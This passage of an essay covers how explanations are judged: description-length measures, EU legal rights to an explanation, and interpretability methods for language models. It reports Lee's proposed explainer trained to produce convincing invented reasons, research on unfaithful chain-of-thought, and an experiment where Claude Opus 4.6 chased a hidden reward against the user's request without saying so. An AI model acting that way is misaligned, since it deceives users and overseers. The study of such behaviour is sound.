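The bottom version is the shortest, and it is also easier to explain because it separates colour from animals. In other cases, a shorter version could be harder to explain. Cutting the link saves 80 bits, so if the new parts had needed another 100 bits of explanation, the reader would have had 20 more bits to take in overall.

Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact bit counts matter less here than how the versions rank. But the ranking also depends on the choice of code, so even the objective measure is objective only after someone has made that choice. If each part or connection takes 80 bits instead of 16, the totals become 2,288, 2,464 and 2,320, and the single block has the lowest total.

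Gauderis and colleagues propose choosing the code so that descriptions people find easy are also short, for example by giving sparse structures short descriptions. They prove that compression then always gives the reader a better explanation. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the code ranks structures in the same order as human difficulty. Checking this assumption requires measuring human difficulty, and they acknowledge that the difficulty of interpretation has been studied much less than structural complexity.

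### An invented example: the leap-year network

An invented network shows how the ranking can change. It takes a year from 1 to 4,000 and outputs 1 if February has 29 days in that year, applying the modern calendar throughout. There are two candidate explanations:

- **Four-year rule:** the year is divisible by 4.
- **Full rule:** the year is divisible by 4, but not by 100 unless also by 400.

The full rule is always right. The four-year rule is wrong for 30 of the years from 1 to 4,000, including 1700, 1800 and 1900, so its error rate is 0.75%.

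If each item in the reader's vocabulary takes 10 bits, the four-year rule takes 20 because it has two items ("divisible by" and "4"), and the full rule takes 60 because it has six. Picking out one year from 4,000 takes about 12 bits, so correcting all 30 of the four-year rule's errors takes about 360. A reader who already knows the term "leap year" can replace the full rule with that one item, which takes 10 bits.

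| Reader | Errors allowed | Four-year rule | Full rule | Shorter explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know "leap year" | 1% | 20 bits | 60 bits | Four-year rule |
| Doesn't know "leap year" | None | 380 bits | 60 bits | Full rule |
| Knows "leap year" | 1% | 20 bits | 10 bits | Full rule |
| Knows "leap year" | None | 380 bits | 10 bits | Full rule |

For a reader who has never heard of leap years, the ranking reverses when the tolerance drops from 1% to zero. At a tolerance of 1%, it reverses when the reader learns one term. The network is the same in every row. Anyone who accepts the scoring values can repeat the calculation and get the same top-ranked explanation, so these reversals are not a matter of taste.

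However, the sums only concern the outputs. The network might have memorised 970 separate years, in which case neither rule would describe how it works. Gauderis and colleagues want a stricter test, with a tolerance for every component, which would detect this.

An explanation can be shorter for a reader who already knows what a leap year is, but somebody had to teach them the term. Defining it takes 70 bits, 10 for the name and 60 for the rule, and each use takes 10 more. Using the term once therefore takes 80 bits in total, compared with 60 for just stating the rule. Using it twice takes 90 bits, compared with 120 for stating the rule twice, so the definition saves bits from the second use on. This is a good reason to teach people new concepts for things that networks do repeatedly, but not for things that happen once.

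### Does the choice of language matter in the end?

A theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the "shortest program" measure in the table of virtues, seems to make the choice of language unimportant. A string of a million letters that alternates between a and b has low complexity, because a program can print "ab" 500,000 times. A string of a million random letters has high complexity, because the program has to contain more or less the whole string.

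The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much. If K1(s) and K2(s) are the complexities of the same string s in two general-purpose languages, then

|K1(s) − K2(s)| ≤ c

where c is a constant that depends on the two languages and not on s.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in the first language that can run anything written in the second. Putting this interpreter in front of the second language's shortest program for s gives a program in the first language that produces s. The new program is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

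This constant, c, is negligible for large objects. A model with 14 gigabytes of parameters takes up 112 billion bits, and an interpreter of 80,000 bits is less than a millionth of that. For short explanations, the constant can be larger than the explanations themselves. If two explanations take 300 and 500 bits in one language, the theorem allows either of them to be up to 80,000 bits longer in another. One could gain up to c bits while the other loses up to c, so the theorem guarantees the same ranking in both languages only if the lengths differ by more than 2c. Here that is 160,000 bits, or about ten pages of text, and the explanations people want to compare rarely differ by that much.

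If the best explanation is the one with the shortest program, a dishonest judge can make any explanation win by choosing the programming language. The judge can change an ordinary language so that the single digit 0 means "print my favourite explanation" and every other program starts with a 1. The new language can still do everything the old one could, with each program one bit longer. But the favourite explanation now has a one-bit program, and no other explanation can have a shorter one.

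Any explanation can be made simple if we may choose any language to state it in. Kitcher and Salmon objected to van Fraassen's account of explanation in the same way, arguing that anything can explain anything if any relevance relation is allowed. Van Fraassen's defenders answered by allowing only the relations that science already accepts. Similarly, we can allow only the languages that readers already use.

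The theorem doesn't strictly cover people, because they aren't programming languages. For people, the nearest thing to an interpreter is teaching. Teaching leap years took 70 bits, but teaching the vocabulary of a chess master or a radiologist can take years. If a network has concepts that nobody can learn, no amount of teaching is enough and there is no constant.

Kolmogorov complexity also can't be calculated for every string by any one program. Suppose a million-bit program could do it. Then a slightly longer program could use it to search all possible strings for one with a complexity of at least two million bits, and print that string. The longer program would itself be a description of the string, but far shorter than two million bits, which is a contradiction. In practice, researchers can only report the shortest description they have found.

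The shortest description may also be unreadable. A reader usually wants to look up one part of an explanation without unpacking the whole thing, which is possible with a well-organised manual but not with a zip file of it. *Evaluating Explanations* calls this property "local decodability" and suggests it as a further virtue. The standard theory doesn't account for it because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which Gauderis and colleagues admit is a poor model of a person.

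### The choices left to the judge

Anyone who scores an explanation has to choose a language, a tolerance for error, a distribution of inputs and a weight for each virtue.

The language of an explanation should depend on its audience. We can test whether a group of doctors knows a certain term, so other people can show when a judge is wrong about this.

The purpose of an explanation determines how much error is acceptable and how to count it. An explanation of a medical network that is wrong about 1% of patients may be good enough for teaching. But if that 1% is everyone with a certain rare disease, the explanation would be useless for deciding whether to treat them with the network's help. Setting a limit on the error for each group of patients would catch this problem, which an average error rate doesn't show.

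The distribution of inputs can matter as much as the tolerance. If the leap-year network only ever receives years from 1901 to 2099, the four-year rule is never wrong, because the only century year in that range is 2000, which is divisible by 400. For readers who don't know the term "leap year", the simple rule is then the better explanation even if no errors are allowed. Gauderis and colleagues note that a judge can also include cases in which researchers have changed the network's activations. An explanation that holds in these cases too describes causes, not just patterns that happen to appear in ordinary data.

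Stating these choices removes much of the subjectivity. "The four-year rule is the better explanation" is true for some people and false for others. "For readers who don't know the term 'leap year', on the years 1 to 4,000, with up to 1% errors, the four-year rule is shorter" is true for everybody who accepts how length is measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* calls such a claim "de-relativized". Stating the choices is a safeguard only if the judge does it before seeing the scores, since otherwise they can pick whichever language or inputs make their favourite explanation win.

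How much weight to give each virtue is the hardest choice to defend. Van Fraassen doubted the value of combining everything into a single number, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi let researchers weigh the virtues differently for different goals. Sometimes the goal does settle the weights. For example, someone checking a model before release has good reason to care most about fruitfulness, because the model will receive inputs that nobody tested. But if two explanations are equally accurate, and one has fewer parts while the other takes fewer bits to describe, a reader with no particular use for either can only choose by taste.

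## Does a complete trace satisfy a legal right to an explanation?

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans, and a new law requires "algorithmic transparency". Lee thinks the bank will predictably respond by offering customers a multi-gigabyte download with each decision, containing all the arithmetic behind it. This would satisfy nobody, but it would comply with a badly written law.

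A six-gigabyte file can hold about a billion operations. An applicant who checked one per second would need about 32 years to check them all.

A European Union law might require an explanation in such a case. In the same talk, Lee said that most legal scholars seemed to think the law was unenforceable as written. The EU's highest court has since ruled on it in a dispute about a phone contract.

### A refusal over ten euros a month

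The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Article 15(1)(h) lets people affected by such a decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers have long argued over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, and *The Right to Explanation* (2025), a law journal article, still described the existence of such a right in the GDPR as contested.

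*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union from 27 February 2025, concerns a woman known as CK. A mobile phone company refused her a contract that cost €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the check. Dun & Bradstreet replied that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told CK enough, including that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

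An Austrian federal court ruled against the company in 2019, but CK received no further information. The city authorities in Vienna, who were supposed to enforce the ruling, decided the company had met its obligation. CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" has to contain.

The Court started with the word "meaningful", which varies in meaning across the law's different language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish use words that convey importance. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another. It also concluded that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", because they can't contest a decision properly without understanding the reasons for it.

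The Court then ruled that a company can't comply just by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or just by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. Lee's bank would be describing every step, so its file wouldn't satisfy the GDPR.

The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. A complicated calculation doesn't excuse a company from this duty. For a credit score, the Court suggested it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

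The law is less clear when the whole calculation is short. Suppose a bank gives one point for every €100 of monthly income, adds five points for certain postcodes, and approves anyone with at least 25 points. An applicant who earns €2,200 and lives outside those postcodes gets 22 points and is refused. The complete trace is "22 + 0 = 22, which is less than 25". Read literally, the Court's objection to describing all the steps applies here too, but its reason for objecting does not, because almost anyone can follow one addition and one comparison. The sensible reading is that a large network's trace fails because it is long and obscure, and that a complete trace as short as this one can be a lawful explanation.

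### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR right covers decisions that a machine makes alone. Banks and employers often have a person make the final decision after looking at a machine's recommendation, and the EU's AI Act has a separate right for such cases. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets people ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

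A list of a billion operations is hard to reconcile with Article 86's phrase "main elements". But Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center (2025) notes, in a manual for businesses written for an Austrian ministry, that Article 86 contains no detailed instructions on how to comply. The article also lacks the GDPR judgment's phrase "actually applied". The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Court's reasoning applies to Article 86 anyway, because both rights exist to let people challenge decisions. BEUC wants official guidelines to say so.

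In November 2024, a court in Sofia hearing a dispute between the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria and a customer asked the Court of Justice what Article 86 entitles a consumer to know (*YETTEL BULGARIA*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). Another set of questions, published by EU Law Radar, mentions "all the calculations and assumptions made, including elementary calculations", which is close to a complete trace. Another question in that set is whether a company meets its duty under Article 86 if an expert has verified the system's result. It would be odd if that were enough, because an expert can confirm that a decision was right without telling the customer anything about how the system reached it.

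It is unclear when people can start using Article 86. Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed parts of it. The amendments don't change Article 86, so formally it has applied since August. But the right depends on a system being "high-risk", and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027. The right therefore probably has little or no practical effect until then, although the amendments don't say so explicitly.

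If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules begin to apply, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline. A bank still using an unchanged scoring system from 2026 could therefore argue that Article 86 doesn't apply, and its customers would have to rely on the GDPR.

### Intelligible to whom?

The law requires explanations to be concise and intelligible, so whether one meets the standard depends on who reads it. Companies must take particular care under the GDPR to use clear and plain language when they address a child. An accountant may understand a paragraph about debt-to-income ratios that is useless to an eighteen-year-old who wants a first phone contract. The Court didn't say whether a company should write for the individual customer or for a typical one.

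Research on learning supports writing explanations for the individual. In *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) argue that people are more likely to learn from an explanation tailored to what they already know. They also warn that an explanation can make people feel they understand when they don't, and that the explanations people learn from aren't always the ones they find satisfying. A survey of customers' satisfaction with their explanations would therefore be a poor test of whether a bank has obeyed the law.

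The law doesn't specify who must be able to understand the explanation, but it does require the explanation to help people contest the decision. That purpose makes a better test possible. One could give the explanation to people similar to the applicant and ask them which data the bank used, what would have changed the result, and what they would dispute. If most of them can't answer, the explanation isn't intelligible to that group. This test measures only what readers took from the explanation, so they could give all the expected answers even if the explanation were false.

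### How could a court check the explanation?

The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation under the GDPR also has to be faithful. In CK's case, "equal weighting" was short and easy to understand, but the court in Vienna saw clear signs that what the company had told her was wrong. The information she received suggested that her credit was very good, while the real assessment had led to a refusal. The Court of Justice said that if the two results differed, the company would have to explain the difference.

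The Vienna court had appointed an expert to work out what information CK needed. The expert listed the data about her that went into the score, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value (for example, everyone between two ages). If the score was a simple weighted sum, this would be enough to redo the whole calculation. To check that the information was true, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, since a formula invented just for CK would probably not reproduce other people's scores.

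Such a list contains other people's data, and the formula may be a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company that objects on these grounds must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer can see. It also ruled against an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The Court was balancing rights and set out no procedure for testing explanations, but once a judge has the material, an expert can test it.

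The easiest test for a neural network is to change the input and run it again. Suppose the bank with the points system tells its applicant, "With €300 more a month, you would have been approved." An expert can enter €2,500 instead of €2,200, get 25 points, and confirm this. But the applicant would also have been approved, with 27 points, if they had lived in a favoured postcode. The bank's explanation passes the test but leaves out the role of the postcode, which the applicant would most want to challenge. The requirement to make clear which data the system used should expose this omission, if the expert also varies the inputs that the bank didn't mention.

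Testing an explanation by changing the inputs is easy when there are only two. With 500, an expert can change them one at a time in 500 runs, but there are 124,750 pairs, and some effects may appear only when two inputs change together. Even if the explanation matched the system's output on every run, that would show only that it is behaviourally faithful. The phrase "the procedure actually applied" seems closer to requiring explanatory faithfulness, which means the explanation must also get the intermediate steps right. The Court didn't discuss this distinction, but its suggestion about changing the data fits the weaker standard, behavioural faithfulness, which may be the only one a company can meet for a large network.

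The bank's six-gigabyte file is still useful, because a computer can compare it with a fresh run of the network to confirm that the bank has handed over the right model and hasn't altered the applicant's data. This check matters in slow cases, since a company may replace its model several times before the case ends. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment in Luxembourg. A bank that wants to be able to prove its explanations should keep the old model and inputs, from which anyone can regenerate the trace.

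### Lee's explanation machine

In the slides for *Rational Machines?*, Lee (2023) predicts that once enforceable laws demand explanations and forbid useless ones, researchers will train an AI system to give a "convincing explanation" for any decision. In his talk, he assumes the system would aim for no more than a dozen steps, since people can follow only short chains of reasoning.

Lee's design has two networks. The first receives the facts of a case and the decision, and writes an explanation. The second receives a decision and an explanation, and guesses whether a human or a machine wrote the explanation. The two train against each other, so that the first gets better at fooling the second. Lee also mentions fine-tuning a language model to write the explanations, and a bank today could ask a good chatbot for one.

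This training doesn't reward the first network for finding out how the decision was made. It has no access to the inside of the network that made the decision, so it would learn to write the sort of reasons people give for such decisions. Lee fears that these reasons would be good enough to make any machine's decision very hard to overturn, which is the opposite of what the law intends.

Under the GDPR judgment, invented reasons are unlawful however convincing they are, but someone has to notice that they are invented. CK had a clue because the company's explanation didn't fit the refusal. Lee's machine would never produce such a mismatch, since it starts from the decision and works backwards. An applicant would see a sensible paragraph that agreed with the outcome and would have little reason to pay for an expert.

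A court could at least test the explainer by asking it to argue both sides. Lee imagines using such a machine this way to get the best case for convicting a defendant and the best case for acquittal, with a person then choosing between them. If the bank's explainer can justify approving an applicant as convincingly as it justifies refusing the same applicant, its fluency is no evidence that the reasons it gives are the real ones. Those reasons might still happen to be true, so the expert would have to go back to changing inputs to check them.

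To show that humans do this too, Lee cites a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a food break. Lee says any of these judges could have given a rational explanation for a refusal, and that it wouldn't have mentioned food.

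The study is weaker evidence than he suggests. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same journal that the cases weren't heard in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break, and were less likely to get parole at any time of day. Danziger and colleagues answered that the effect remained after they accounted for lawyers. In 2016, the psychologist Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings take longer. Judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break would hear mostly short ones at the end of a session, which tend to end in refusal. His simulations showed that such planning could produce part of the drop in favourable rulings even if hunger had no effect, and he concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect.

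So the judges' stated reasons may have been closer to the truth than Lee allows. His warning about machines doesn't depend on the study, because it rests on what their training rewards. The dispute about the judges is hard to settle because nobody can have a judge hear the same prisoner's case before lunch and again after lunch, with no memory of the first hearing. An expert with access to the bank's loan network can run a comparable test by submitting the same application a thousand times and changing one entry each time.

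## How do researchers judge explanations of large language models?

Researchers with a copy of a model can change its intermediate activations as well as its inputs, so they can test an explanation's intermediate steps. An expert who tests a bank's network for a court may only be able to change the inputs. Researchers still have to decide whether an explanation is good enough. In practice, they judge it by whether they feel they have learned something, whether another model can use it, or whether it works for a particular task.

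### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a method for drawing attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps a language model takes towards its next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time.

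Before the 2026 results on readable neurons, both teams thought that single neurons were too polysemantic to serve as the parts of a diagram. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers using a list of features. Training penalises the transcoder for missing the real outputs and for having many features active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains a reader has to follow. The list for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.

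Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model that doesn't match the original very well. For a small 18-layer test model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, although Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easiest ones.

Researchers therefore build a corrected copy of the model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between its output and the transcoder's at each layer, and add that difference to the copy as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also fix the copy's attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) to match the original's. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the corrections would make even a useless transcoder match.

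With those parts fixed, the influences on each feature simply add up, and every arrow in the graph has a definite size:

influence of A on B = activation of A × strength of the connection from A to B

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program scores each node by its influence on the output along all possible paths and removes the weakest. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report how much different amounts of pruning cost:

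| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that the graph still accounts for. Removed nodes and error nodes lower the score.

A person then shortens the graph further by hand. In one graph, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but all that mattered for the acronym was that the word starts with D, so the researchers merged them into one box. They tried to automate this grouping but found no method that was good enough. They didn't measure how sensible the groups were and left readers to judge that. They also chose not to measure how much of the output the final diagram accounts for, because it leaves out "boring" but necessary features, such as those that indicate that a prompt is about maths. The only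 step without a score is therefore the one that reduces dozens of nodes to a handful of boxes and produces the explanation people read.

### What the interventions check

The "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin" explanation comes from one of these diagrams. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which promoted "Austin". It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

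To test the Texas step, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model, Haiku, and switched on California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence because the answer came from the original model, and an inaccurate graph of its computation would probably have predicted the wrong change. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects.

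Other parts of the checking are weaker. When the researchers change a feature, they hold the activations up to a chosen layer at set values, so any effect before that layer automatically agrees with the graph. They usually try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. They also tend to change whole groups of features and check only whether the effects go in the right direction, although the graph's predictions are much more detailed.

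In broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence the graphs assigned to pairs of features and the effect of removing the first feature of each pair. The corrected copy and the original model responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew over later layers. Errors also compounded in the compact proofs, though those were worst-case errors rather than measured ones.

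An explanation that fits one experiment can fail in another. Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. That would fit if the model now added 9 to itself, got 18, and kept the 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into such "numerology". There is still good evidence for the separate paths, because the tens digit stayed the same in both experiments.

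### "Satisfying insight"

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they admit that this is hard to quantify. They built the tool and also decided when its results were satisfying, and they don't define "satisfying".

Whether an explanation is "satisfying" depends partly on the reader's knowledge and purpose. A trained researcher can spot key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually gets the overall picture in one or two hours, while a newcomer would find the same graph confusing. The Dallas graph may satisfy somebody who wonders whether Haiku reasons in two steps, but not somebody who needs to know when it will get a capital wrong. Even two equally experienced researchers with the same purpose could disagree about whether a graph was good enough.

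A larger problem is that readers can find a false graph satisfying or a true one disappointing. Lindsey and colleagues say that their most consistent finding is "massive complexity", and that an accurate description of the mechanisms apparently needs an overwhelmingly large graph. If so, the graphs that satisfy people may be the ones that leave out the most. The interventions protect against this to some extent, because researchers use them to test an explanation after someone has found it satisfying.

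The criterion is fine for choosing which graphs to follow up. Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope, which is valuable because of the discoveries it makes possible. But even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, so the figure doesn't mean that the researchers understand a quarter of Haiku.

Some of the failures have a known cause. Haiku answers "B" when asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces this answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. That step depends on the model's attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining.

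Newer versions are meant to fill this gap. The research group OpenMOSS has added interpretable attention features to the graphs, and the website Neuronpedia lets anyone generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the original method available for open models, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a software library tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes an attempt to automate reading the graphs, so far only for short factual prompts on a model with about 2 billion parameters.

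In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) test, without a human reader, whether the reasoning a model writes before its answer reflects how it reached the answer. They build a small attribution graph for each sentence of the reasoning, compress the graphs with a neural network, and calculate how far the result is from a similar representation of the written sentences. A large distance counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. This method worked better than earlier detectors on four datasets. But the reasoning in those datasets was labeled faithful or unfaithful on the basis of observable signs, so the result depends on how accurate the labels are.

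### Can another model use the label?

Each box in an attribution graph has a label, such as "Texas", which somebody chose after looking at text that activates the features in that box. If the label is wrong, the explanation is wrong even if every arrow is right. Nobody can check millions of labels by hand, so researchers use language models to check them.

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard procedure in 2023, for single neurons:

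1. A language model sees passages that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation on each token, and writes a label.
2. A language model that sees only the label and some new text guesses the neuron's activation on each token.
3. A program compares the guesses with the real activations.

The score is a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a label that doesn't help. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label and score all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. About 1.7% scored above 0.7, where the guesses account for roughly half of the variation in the activations. Cammarata's figure for a recent model is much higher, at 90%, but he counted in a different way.

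Researchers soon used the same procedure on features from sparse autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the procedure's main weakness, which Bills and colleagues had pointed out themselves. A label can score well by describing something that correlates with what the feature detects, and it may then fail on different text.

Ameisen and colleagues made a mistake of this kind when they labelled a feature by hand. They called it "the sum ends in 5" based on examples of text. They then tested it on every addition problem with numbers below 100 and found that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Such sums do end in 5, so all the examples had fitted the wrong label.

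A scoring test could easily miss this error. Suppose the feature responds to 6 + 9 in either order. If the test mixes passages that activate the feature with random text, the wrong label scores almost perfectly, because random text contains few sums. If the test covers all 100 pairs of final digits, the wrong label predicts activity for the ten pairs whose sum ends in 5, and is right about two of them. Its accuracy is still 92%, because it correctly predicts no activity for the other 90 pairs. A researcher would notice the error only by checking the ten positive predictions separately.

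In another 2023 study, Jing Huang and colleagues applied stricter tests to the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether a neuron responds to everything its label describes and to nothing else, and whether changing the neuron affects how the model handles that concept. Even the highest-scoring labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the labels suggested.

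Recent scores are much higher, partly because the tests are easier. Guessing every token's activation is slow, so many researchers now ask only whether a passage activates the feature at all. Tigges and colleagues reported 95% accuracy on a test like this in 2026. They also ran a harder test, in which they put activations simulated from the labels back into the model. This better measures whether the labels capture what the model needs.

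Anyone can rerun such a test and get roughly the same score, which is a clear advantage over judging whether an explanation is "satisfying". But the score still depends on the reader, which is now a language model. A label full of organic chemistry can score well if the model knows chemistry, even if the people who need the explanation don't. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that human labels, despite their trouble with sums, were still more reliable than automatic ones.

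### Putting activations into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduces a method that describes a whole activation, whereas labels describe one feature at a time. An activation here is the full list of numbers in the residual stream at one layer and token. The method uses two modified copies of the model being explained. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activation where a word would normally go and describes it in a few short paragraphs of English. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone.

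The two copies train together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of always guessing the average activation)

Both errors are average squared distances. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a description that doesn't help. The trained systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

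Under this formula, a description can score well without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became gibberish as the score rose. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which they ask to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in a text. After this step, the score is already 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style it has learned.

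The method has led to some discoveries. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions included "Russian" long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, which suggested that the model was persistently representing the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found examples of this.

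The descriptions also contain many falsehoods. Some mention quotations or people that don't appear in the text, and the rate of such errors stays about the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading for general themes, especially ones that recur over several tokens, and confirming any finding with another method. The method is also limited by how much text it has to generate. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every activation at one layer in a 10,000-token conversation takes five million tokens.

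### Identifying without explaining

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that the description's claims about it are true.

Their example is a description with two parts. One part lists apologetic words on which the activation occurs, such as "unfortunately", and the other claims that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the claim about the decision does not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the reconstruction. An intervention that changes the activation could expose the false claim, because the two claims imply different effects on the model's behavior.

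Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence that the words in a description matter. In one experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that the model would get a reward for even numbers. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this activation affects the choice, but reply that it could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and that all of these would respond to the edit in the same way.

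Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted individual claims about the text from descriptions. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which seems to favour the method. But deleting false claims on a related subject worsened it more than deleting false claims on an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld point out that this would happen if the score depends on closeness to the subject rather than truth. Both trends were noisy, and the test didn't cover claims about the model's own processing, which people most want to check.

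An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports the critics. Before training systems for reconstruction, the researchers prepared some to give plausible descriptions and others to give implausible ones, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs. Reconstruction training raised the rate of plausible descriptions only from 0.08% to 0.7% in the systems that started with implausible ones, and lowered it from 21% to 7.6% in the others. If the same holds for larger systems, the plausibility comes from the preparation, not the training objective. However, the systems in this experiment were poor from the start, and Anthropic's became somewhat more informative during training. On one classification test, for example, accuracy based on the Opus 4.6 descriptions rose from 83% to 86%.

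The argument is convincing as a criticism of the score. It is weaker as a criticism of the method because, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions as hypotheses and look for other evidence. However, that evidence is easiest to find where the stakes are lowest. A researcher can search training data for mistranslated prompts, but there is no independent record of whether a model secretly believes it is being tested.

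Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to get around this by varying how much a situation resembled a test. The descriptions showed signs of suspicion more often in test-like situations and tended to show them less often when the researchers made prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that only reflected whether a prompt sounded artificial would follow the same pattern.

They propose reporting the two kinds of claim separately and marking claims about what an activation does as unverified until they pass an intervention. To test a claim, a researcher would edit it and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the researcher can add the difference to the model's activations and check whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts. This is the kind of check that Lindsey and colleagues used for Texas,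 but it takes less work because the description has already suggested where to look.

### Usefulness on a task

Researchers can judge an explanation by whether it helps somebody do something, rather than by whether it is true. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this usefulness "pragmatic utility" and count it among the virtues of explanations. Researchers have tested sparse autoencoder features this way, for example by using them to remove knowledge from a model or to build classifiers.

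In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They now choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and use the simplest method that works, even if that is just prompting the model or reading its written reasoning.

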